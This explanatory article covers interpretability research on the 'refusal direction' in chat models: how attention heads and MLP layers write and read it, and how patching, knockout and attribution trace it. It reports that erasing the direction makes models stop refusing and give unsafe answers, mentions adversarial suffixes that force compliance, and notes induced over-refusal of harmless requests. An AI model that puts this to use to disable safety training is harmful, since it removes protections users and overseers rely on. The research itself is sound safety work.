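# Components that write and read the refusal direction inside transformers

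## What is the refusal direction, and what does it mean to write or read it?

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ, and on which the model's refusals depend. Chat models are large language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to turn down requests that could do harm. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Before the first word appears, the network has already turned the request into long lists of numbers, its activations, which anyone can inspect in a model with public weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that they could switch refusal off and on by changing the activations along a single direction. Their result left open which parts of the network put the signal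 along that direction and which parts act on it. Answering those questions requires a description of the network that keeps the contributions of its parts separate.

### The transformer as a running sum

Chat models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network), and neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the updates are

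$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention takes its input from token $i$ and every token before it. The MLP layer works on token $i$ alone, so only attention can carry information about a harmful word to later tokens.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus every component's output so far. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component adds its opposite, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that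 this persistence allows any component's output to influence any later component.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at token $i$ as

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

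where $d_h$ is the size of the head's small internal space, often 64 or 128. The right-hand formula is the QK circuit. It compares a query computed from token $i$ with a key computed from each token $j$, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. The left-hand formula contains the OV circuit, which takes a value from each attended token and converts it into the vector that the head adds to the stream. The two halves are separable. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one to record the attention weights and a second with those weights frozen; in the second run each head is a plain linear map. It follows that a head can fail to pass on a harm signal for two unrelated reasons: it attends to the wrong tokens, or it attends to the right ones and copies something else.

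An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe each hidden unit, or neuron, as a pattern detector paired with a fixed vector. The better the input matches the pattern, the more of that vector the layer adds.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at the last token into one score for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so each word's score is itself a sum of contributions, one from each component. Layer normalisation complicates this sum because it rescales the stream before each component takes its input, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalisation becomes a fixed linear map, plus a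 constant, only if one holds that scale constant.

### Where the answer takes shape

Before a user's request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special tokens that separate one message from the next (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The template tokens that matter here come between the request and the answer. They are identical for every request, so any difference between two requests at these positions must have arrived through attention. The model also produces the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens.

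Refusal depends heavily on the template tokens after the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these tokens are missing. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that various safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens when making safety decisions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that activations in four open-weight models effectively use only 8 to 15 dimensions at the token where the template ends and the answer begins, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models with a reported comparison.

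### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at every layer $l$ and every template token $i$, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

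Individual requests differ in topic, wording and length. Averaging removes most of this variation and leaves how harmful requests typically differ from harmless ones. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and the unit vector $\hat r = r/\|r\|$ gives only the direction.

The formula yields one candidate for each pair of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues kept a single vector per model, the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on anything else. The layer and token that give the best vector vary between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found their best vectors at layer 15 and the last token in Gemma 2 2B, at layer 12 and the fourth token from the end in Llama 3.2 3B, and at layer 20 and the eighth from the end in Qwen 3 8B. A refusal direction is therefore specific to one model, layer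 and token position, and only components before that layer can have contributed to it.

A difference between averages could be a by-product that nothing downstream uses, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They first used 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unaltered models refused. When they erased the part of the activations along $\hat r$ throughout the network, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. They then used 100 harmless requests and added $r$ to the stream at the layer it came from, and the models refused these too. For example, when asked to list three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers scored answers both by searching for stock refusal phrases and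 by using a separate classifier to detect unsafe content, since a phrase search cannot tell a harmful answer from an incoherent one.

The first test shows that the direction is necessary for refusal in these models, and the second shows that it is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that it might not apply to untested models, including proprietary ones. Researchers have since found directions with the same effect in newer open models, such as Qwen 3 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2.

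Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although the directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals based on inability. The difference-in-means vector is best treated as one well-defined direction within a larger region, and one such direction is enough to measure what each component contributes.

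Its name is also only a functional label. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They built it by averaging over requests, and because the models refuse almost every harmful request and hardly any harmless one, the average cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two using requests where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model accepts. Activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last template token.

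The same work adds a question to harmless requests, asking whether they could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction flips the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because a model can also say "No" to refuse. A direction taken at the template tokens probably contains some of both, but more refusal than harm.

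### Writing and reading

With the stream as a sum, writing has an exact definition. A component $c$ with output $o_c$ writes the refusal direction to the extent that its output has a part along it:

$$w_c = \hat r \cdot o_c.$$

For a single head, $o_c$ is the vector after the head's own output matrix and before the other heads' vectors join it, which is how *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads. A write can be negative, in which case the component works against the signal. The writes add up exactly, because projection is linear:

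$$\hat r \cdot x^{(l)} = \hat r \cdot \mathrm{embedding} + \sum_{c \text{ before } l} w_c.$$

A component that writes the same amount along $r$ on harmful and harmless requests contributes nothing to the difference between them. To calculate a component's share of that difference, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts its mean output on harmless requests from its mean output on harmful ones, projects the result onto $r$, and divides by $\|r\|^2$. At a single token position, the shares of everything upstream add up to one.

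A component reads the refusal direction if its output changes when only the part of its input along $\hat r$ changes, that is, if $o_c(x + t\hat r)$ differs from $o_c(x)$ for some number $t$. Reading is a matter of degree, since the rescaling before each component lets any change in the stream slightly affect every input. Cheng and colleagues sort the connections in their models by where they end, which gives five entry points. The direction can enter a head through its queries and change which tokens the head attends to from the current position. Through the keys, it changes how much attention a position receives from later ones. Through the values, it changes what the head copies without changing the attention weights. It can also enter an MLP layer, where it may push neurons past their activation threshold, or reach the unembedding and shift word scores directly.

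A residual stream of just three numbers can illustrate both definitions. Suppose that, at the last template token, attention head A and MLP layer B respond only to harmful requests.

| Contribution | Harmful request | Harmless request | Write on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Head A | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.8 |
| MLP layer B | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | 3.2 |
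| Residual stream | (2, 3, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | 5.0 |

The difference between the two streams is $r = (0, 3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Head A writes $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and layer B writes $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. The sum of their outputs points along the refusal direction, although neither output does on its own.

A later MLP layer, C, reads the direction. It computes $\hat r \cdot x$, subtracts a threshold of 2, and adds any positive remainder to the first number of the stream, which the unembedding turns into the score for "Sorry". C adds 3 on the harmful request and nothing on the harmless one. If A's output is removed, the signal falls from 5 to 3.2 and C adds only 1.2. If B's output is removed, the signal falls to 1.8, which is below the threshold, and C adds nothing. Removing A, which supplies 36% of the signal, therefore reduces C's response by 60%, while removing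 B, which supplies 64%, eliminates it. Because of the threshold, these effects are not proportional to the sizes of the writes. A component can also use the same numbers in the stream without reading the direction. For example, one with input weights (0, 4, −3) gets $12 - 12 = 0$ from the harmful stream and 0 from the harmless one.

Layer C also shows why papers can disagree about which components write refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the unembedding to the stream just before and just after a component acts, and defines the component's "refusal writing" as the change in the combined score of refusal words relative to that of compliance words. By that measure C does all the writing in the example, whereas by the projection measure A and B do all of it, because C's output has no part along $\hat r$. A finding that MLP layers "write refusal" in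 Weng and colleagues' sense is therefore partly about components that turn the signal into words, and it can be true even if attention heads write the direction.

### One direction, many possible components

A single refusal direction need not come from a single component. In the toy example, two components build a direction that neither has alone. The two tests by Arditi and colleagues don't show how many components write the refusal direction or which reader matters. Erasing the direction cancels every write to it at once, so the result would be the same whether one head or a hundred had supplied the signal. Adding the vector to the stream bypasses the writers and makes the signal available to every later component, so this test can't identify the reader that matters. Arditi and colleagues did rank individual heads by their writes to the direction in one small model, as part of an experiment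 on adversarial suffixes (machine-optimised strings that make a model comply), but their 13-model result does not depend on that ranking.

The effect of removing a single component can be hard to interpret, because later components take their input from the altered stream and may make up for the loss. Siu and colleagues found this redundancy in all four models they studied, so they looked for sets of components that jointly account for the effect. They counted each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, and their sets contained between 28% and 48% of the components upstream of the chosen layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the set contained 13 of the 27 components (five attention layers and eight MLP layers).

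## How can researchers tell which components write or read the direction?

Researchers trace the refusal signal either by measuring an ordinary run of the model or by intervening, which means changing something inside the run and recording what happens to the answer. Measurements show where the signal is, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether anything depends on it. Different interventions test different kinds of dependence.

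### Measurements on an unaltered run

Direct attribution to the refusal direction computes the projection $\hat r \cdot o_c$, which defines writing, for every component in a single run. But it attributes each write only to the component that added the vector, so if an early head writes something else that causes a later head to write the direction, the early head's role is missed. A large write also doesn't prove that any later component uses it.

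Direct attribution to output words replaces $\hat r$ with a difference between word vectors. The unembedding holds one vector $u_t$ for each word $t$. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, averages the vectors of a set $R$ of refusal words and subtracts the vector of $a$, the first meaningful word of the model's answer to a matched harmless request:

$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} u_t - u_a, \qquad A_c = \frac{\gamma \odot o_c}{s(x)} \cdot d.$$

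Here $s(x)$ is the number by which the final normalisation layer divides the full stream $x$, and $\gamma$ holds that layer's learned weights. A high $A_c$ means the component directly raises words like "Sorry" over words like "Sure". The method largely misses components that act through other components. In Qwen 3 8B, for example, a head that affects several later heads ranks only 292nd of 1,152. The top of the ranking also depends on the choice of words. When Frank used "The" as the answer word for every request, only two of the top five heads stayed in the top five.

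The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the highest-scoring words. This gives a quick impression of what the vector promotes, but an unreadable list proves little because later layers may transform the vector before it affects any word. Cheng and colleagues found no words about refusal or harm when they applied the lens to the refusal vector of Llama 3.2 3B. Such words did appear after the vector passed through the OV circuits of individual heads, although the researchers hand-picked the words they displayed from the top 20.

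A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "harmful", from the activations at one layer. High accuracy shows that the information is easily accessible in those activations, provided the probe has not just memorised its examples. Frank's probes for politically sensitive prompts reached accuracies of up to 100%, but probes trained on randomly shuffled labels could also reach 100%. When tested on a political category left out of training, the real probes kept 91–100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

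Even a sound probe doesn't show what the model does with the information the probe detects. Probes recognised sensitive topics with 94–99% accuracy in four models that behaved very differently. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B answered with propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%.

### Swapping and removing activations

Activation patching needs two similar requests that the model treats differently, such as "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I wash a car?" The researcher runs the model on one request and stores its activations, then runs it on the other request with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

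Copying an activation from a run on a refused request into a run on a harmless one tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce a refusal, while copying from the harmless run into the refused one tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call these denoising and noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and warn that the two are not symmetric. For example, a late component's activation already carries the effects of earlier components, so copying it may restore the whole behaviour even when copying the earlier components one at a time has no effect.

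Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the car example, it can't find heads that recognise a question, because both requests are questions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the right name. Three heads copy that name to the output. Patching missed most of them when the researchers changed one name in the sentence, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed two other names.

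An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component. Path patching limits the change to one chosen recipient, so researchers can tell whether a head affects that recipient directly or only through another component.

Knockout replaces a component's output with zeros, an average or the activation from an unrelated text. Researchers can also knock out a single attention link, so that one token can no longer pass information to another. In both cases, they check whether the behaviour persists with the rest of the network in place. Knockout is less precise than patching between matched requests because it removes everything the component contributes, including things unrelated to harm.

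Removing any component is likely to do some damage. When Frank zeroed ten random heads in Qwen 3 8B, one at a time, the contributions of selected later heads to refusal words fell by 3.9% on average and by up to 7.7%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrects for this by comparing the effect of each knockout with the effect of knocking out a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLP layers.

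### Scoring connections and circuits

Patching every connection between components takes a separate run for each, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects from a handful of runs. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

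$$\mathrm{score}(u,v) = (u - u^*)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\, m\!\left(x^* + \tfrac{i}{T}(x - x^*)\right)}{\partial v}.$$

- $x$ is the input that produces the behaviour and $x^*$ the one that doesn't, both as embeddings, because a program can blend numbers but not words.
- $u - u^*$ is the difference between the upstream component's outputs on the two inputs, which is the change that a patch would make.
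- $m$ is the outcome score, such as the score of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure".
- $\partial m/\partial v$ is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes when the input to the downstream component changes slightly.
- $T$ is the number of blends between $x^*$ and $x$ over which the method averages the gradient. Hanna and colleagues used 5 and Cheng and colleagues used 10.

The averaging fixes a flaw in plain edge attribution patching, which takes the gradient only at $x$. If the outcome score has levelled off there, the gradient is zero and an important connection appears unimportant. Cheng and colleagues adapted the formula to refusal by comparing runs with and without the refusal vector added, so their intermediate points are runs with a fraction of the vector added.

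The scores are still estimates, and in tests by Hanna and colleagues, circuits built from actual patching sometimes reproduced the behaviour better. Rankings also depend on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with another attribution method and found that their circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

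A circuit is a subset of the model's connections that is meant to produce the behaviour by itself. To test this, researchers give every connection outside the circuit $C$ its value from the run without the behaviour. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, so a score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full effect and a score of 0 means it recovers none. Cheng and colleagues counted a circuit as faithful at a score of 0.85. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the behaviour.

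A large enough random selection of connections might score as high as the circuit the search found, so Cheng and colleagues tested random circuits twice as large as their own. These recovered less than 10% of the effect. To check for a second complete route to refusal, they also tested the complement, meaning all the connections outside the circuit. The complement scored close to 0.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a published circuit and found that the score changed when the test replaced connections instead of components, or used activations from other prompts instead of averages. One version of the test gave a median score well over 100%.

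A faithful circuit is not necessarily specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, knocking out a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out the circuits of other tasks. Likewise, if removing a set of components stops refusal, the model may need those components for almost everything it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that removal destroys it, and that the effect holds on new examples.

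### Two heads where one would do

The methods can disagree even when each works correctly. Suppose heads A and B each write 5 units along the refusal direction on a harmful request and none on a harmless one. A later MLP layer reads the total and adds one point to the score of "Sorry" for each unit, up to a maximum of 4. The model refuses only when the layer adds all 4 points. The harmful request produces a total of 10 units, more than twice what refusal needs.

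| Method | Head A | Head B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the refusal direction | 5 units | 5 units | 10 units |
| Attribution to output words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching from the harmful run into the harmless run | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Patching from the harmless run into the harmful run | still refuses | still refuses | complies |
| Knockout with zeros | still refuses | still refuses | complies |
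| Edge attribution, gradient at the harmful request only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 2 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Faithfulness of a circuit with the reader and these heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either head can trigger refusal without the other. A researcher who only knocked out single heads would conclude that neither matters, and one who only patched them into harmless runs would conclude that each controls refusal. As in the earlier three-number example, attribution to output words credits only the MLP layer. The plain gradient is zero because the reader's output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients average the gradient from 0 to 10 units. It is 1 for the first 40% of that range and 0 after that, so each head scores $5 \times 0.4 = 2$.

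The complement test would not reveal the redundancy either. If a circuit consists of head A and the reader, its complement contains head B but not the reader. The complement's faithfulness is therefore 0, as it would be if B were irrelevant. A low score for the complement rules out a separate complete route to refusal, but not spare writers that feed the same reader.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate. If each head wrote 3 units instead of 5, it would be an AND gate, because neither head could reach 4 alone and both would be necessary. Knocking out either head would then stop the refusal, but patching either one alone into the harmless run would not produce a refusal. Distinguishing the two cases requires both knocking out heads and patching them in, singly and in pairs.

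### What counts as a refusal

All these interventions need an outcome measure, which for tracing is usually the difference in score between a refusal word and a compliance word, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". This difference changes smoothly, so it shows partial effects. For example, patching one 3-unit head gives 3 of the 4 points, although the model still complies. However, damage to the network can look like a real effect. When the model strongly favours "Sure", any intervention that scrambles the network lowers that word's score and so appears to promote refusal.

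Probabilities are less reliable for tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probabilities can also hide components that suppress a word. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no head could reduce it by more than that. A head that suppresses "Sorry" would be just as hard to detect on a harmless request, where that word is already very unlikely.

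Word scores usually cover only the start of an answer, so researchers also have the model write out the answer. For harmless requests, Cheng and colleagues searched the answers for 12 stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". This search takes little compute but misses unusual refusals. For harmful requests, they used a judge model, LlamaGuard 2, which labels an answer safe or unsafe. The two measures can differ on the same text because an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase.

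Researchers can check automated labels against human ones. Three judge models estimated that 57.9% of roughly 2,400 answers from Phi-4-mini were refusals. After Frank corrected for errors found in a human-labelled sample, the estimate rose to 69.7%.

An intervention can have a clear internal effect without changing the answer. If "Sorry" scores 8 points higher than "Sure" and a knockout narrows the gap by 3, the model still outputs "Sorry". Frank found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B. Knocking out one head weakened the contributions of two of the three later heads tested, but intervening on whole bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

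The size of the internal effect may also be a poor predictor of refusal in individual answers. Across 96 human-labelled answers from Phi-4-mini under different interventions, the change along a direction separating harmful from harmless requests correlated with refusal at 0.43. Within each intervention the correlation was −0.09, although most interventions left too little variation in the answers for a precise estimate. The overall correlation therefore came mainly from differences between the interventions.

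### Normalisation and unnatural activations

Removing a component also changes the scale of everything that remains, because the number $S$ by which a normalisation layer divides the stream grows with the stream's length. If a knockout shortens the stream, the divisor falls to $S'$ and all the other contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in a word's score $z$ when no later head or MLP layer responds:

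$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the removed head's own contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10, and its removal makes the divisor 2% too large for the new stream, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then falls by $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$ instead of 0.5, and the head looks less important than it is.

The rescaling can also make components appear to depend on one another when they can't. After Frank knocked out a head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the measured contributions of heads in layers 8 and 12 changed slightly, even though layer 13 comes later and can't influence them. The rescaling can account for these changes, so Frank did not count those heads as dependent on the one in layer 13.

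Interventions can also put the network into states that no real text would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason not to replace activations with zeros or averages. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem when they corrupted prompts with random noise. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the upstream heads that guide them recovered the model's full preference for the right name when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. Matched pairs of real requests are therefore safer, though an activation taken from one real request may still not fit the prompt it is inserted into.

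### Later components that compensate

In the two-head example, head B writes the same amount whether or not A is there. In real networks, the remaining components can change what they write when researchers remove one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation, called self-repair, after removing single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They measure it as the change in a word's score minus the change in the removed head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

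Some of this self-repair comes from the rescaling effect, which offset around 30% of a head's contribution on average in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the measure as only a rough indication. Some also comes from components that normally cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 10 points to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 7, so the score falls by only 3. Attention heads can do this too. In GPT-2 small, two heads that lower the correct name's score account for 39% of the self-repair on the name task, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

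Self-repair varies widely from word to word and sometimes exceeds the original loss, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda recommend not replacing a component's output with zeros, holding the normalisation scale constant during a knockout, or using path patching. They also think self-repair seldom hides the most important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that their effects are still visible after partial repair. Researchers using knockouts are more likely to wrongly include or exclude components of moderate importance. Refusal may involve many of these, since Siu and colleagues found large sets of components.

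## Which attention heads write the refusal direction?

Arditi and Obeso (2023) made an early attempt to trace refusal to individual attention heads in *Refusal mechanisms*, a set of experiments on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 that preceded their 13-model study. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests from the template "Tell me how to make a ...", so the two sets differ only in the object, which is either dangerous, such as a gun, or harmless, such as a pie. They measured refusal with the usual difference in score between "Sorry" and "Sure".

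Arditi and Obeso began by copying the whole residual stream from a harmful run into a harmless one, one layer and token at a time. Three regions changed the score. Two were unsurprising. Patching the object's own token in early layers swaps one object for another, and patching the last token in late layers swaps the nearly finished output. The third region was in layers 5 to 15, at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn, a template token that is the same in every request. Copying the stream there at layer 9 carried over the harm signal without the harmful object, so the model refused to explain how to make a pie, and its refusal still mentioned the pie.

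To find where this signal came from, they patched the outputs of individual components at the same token. Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of the effect, and six of the 192 heads in those layers passed the researchers' threshold. Patching only these six produced a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help with the pie but warned that it could not provide a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients. When the researchers doubled the six heads' contributions, the model opened with a clear refusal but then gave some general advice about pies. The evidence consists of sample answers rather than refusal rates.

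Arditi and Obeso had selected the six heads for their effect on output words, not for sharing a direction. For each head, they subtracted the mean output on harmless requests from the mean output on harmful ones, and the six differences still pointed in similar directions. Adding the average of the six differences to the residual stream in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie.

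A reader then asked whether suppressing the heads would stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Arditi and Obeso replied that they had tried replacing the heads' outputs with those from a harmless run, and had also tried knocking the heads out. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that the six heads were sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways could also trigger it. The OR gate in the earlier two-head example works the same way.

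Subtracting the shared direction from the stream at the same token did suppress refusal. The natural explanation is that other components also write along that direction, since subtraction, unlike removing six heads, can cancel their contributions too. Alternatively, later components may have compensated for the missing heads, or the subtraction may have pushed the stream further than removing the heads did. In each case, finding heads that can cause a refusal does not identify the heads that refusal depends on.

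The list of heads also depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other prompt templates, four heads appeared every time. All the harmful requests in the main experiment concerned dangerous objects, so other kinds, such as requests for help with fraud or harassment, might involve different heads.

### One leading head and a long tail in OLMo-3

A threshold picks out the strongest heads but doesn't measure the combined contribution of the weaker ones. For a fuller account, Reblitz-Richardson divided the write along the refusal direction among the individual heads of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 32 layers. He took the direction from layer 16, at the token where the template ends and the model's answer begins.

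Such an accounting is only valid if the parts add up to the whole, and in OLMo-3 a simple calculation fails this test. The model normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream receives a rescaled version of what each head produces. The corrected write of head $h$ is

$$w_h = \hat r \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot o_h}{\mathrm{rms}(a)},$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output, $a$ is the combined output of all heads in the layer, $\mathrm{rms}(a)$ is the root mean square of its entries, and $\gamma$ holds the normalisation layer's learned weights. Without the correction, the reconstructed total was 3.05 times the true one. With it, the ratio was 0.9999. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't normalise outputs in this way, and there the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

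These are the ten heads with the largest scores:

| Layer and head | Write along the refusal direction | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 23 | +0.742 | +0.756 |
| Layer 15, head 2 | +0.302 | +0.368 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | +0.334 | +0.347 |
| Layer 15, head 0 | +0.265 | +0.285 |
| Layer 11, head 20 | +0.246 | +0.274 |
| Layer 16, head 21 | +0.172 | +0.197 |
| Layer 14, head 22 | +0.178 | +0.193 |
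| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.175 | +0.189 |
| Layer 13, head 29 | +0.139 | +0.144 |
| Layer 15, head 15 | −0.130 | −0.142 |

The last column, which Reblitz-Richardson calls channel-matched specificity, addresses the problem that a head writing anything at this token is likely to write something along the refusal direction by chance. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the activations here effectively use only about 15, which makes the channel narrow. Two unrelated directions in a space of $n$ equally used dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.26 for 15. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion note by the same author, describes a badly misleading case in which a direction known to belong to a group projected onto that group less strongly than a random direction did.

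A channel-matched score should correct for this by comparing a head's write along the refusal direction with its writes along other directions in the same channel. Reblitz-Richardson gives no formula for the scores, so this interpretation rests on the measure's name and the baselines he uses elsewhere in the paper. The correction makes little difference, since no score in the table differs from the raw write by more than 0.07 and the ranking hardly changes.

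Head 23 in layer 16 accounts for 11.7% of the total specificity, and the top ten heads account for 45%. Reaching 80% takes 67 heads. These percentages appear to use the absolute values of the scores. If head 23's score of 0.756 is 11.7% of the total, the total is about 6.46. The absolute values of the top ten scores add up to 2.90, which is 45% of 6.46, while the signed scores add up to 2.61, which is 40%. The 45% therefore seems to include head 15 in layer 15, which writes against refusal. The other nine heads, which write towards refusal, account for about 43%.

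OLMo-3-7B has 32 heads per layer, so the 67 heads are about an eighth of the 544 heads up to and including layer 16. The writing is far from evenly spread across heads, but it involves many more than a circuit of a few heads. MLP layers also write the direction, contributing 38% of the total. Reblitz-Richardson also found distributed writing in Llama 3.1 8B, so the long tail is not unique to OLMo-3.

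Eight of the ten heads are in layers 14 to 16, just before the point of measurement. Heads in later layers could not have appeared in the table, but some of them might have ranked at the top if the direction had been taken from layer 20.

The table also measures only how much each head writes, and in this model writing along the layer-16 direction doesn't necessarily support refusal. Reblitz-Richardson erased that direction from the output of layer 16 and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, because the model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. In another test, editing the model's weights did eliminate refusals. Perhaps later layers restore or replace the signal when only one layer lacks it, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

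### Head locations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* applies the same method to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which makes it easier to compare where the heads are in each model. All three models had first been trained further to refuse both questions they couldn't answer and unsafe requests.

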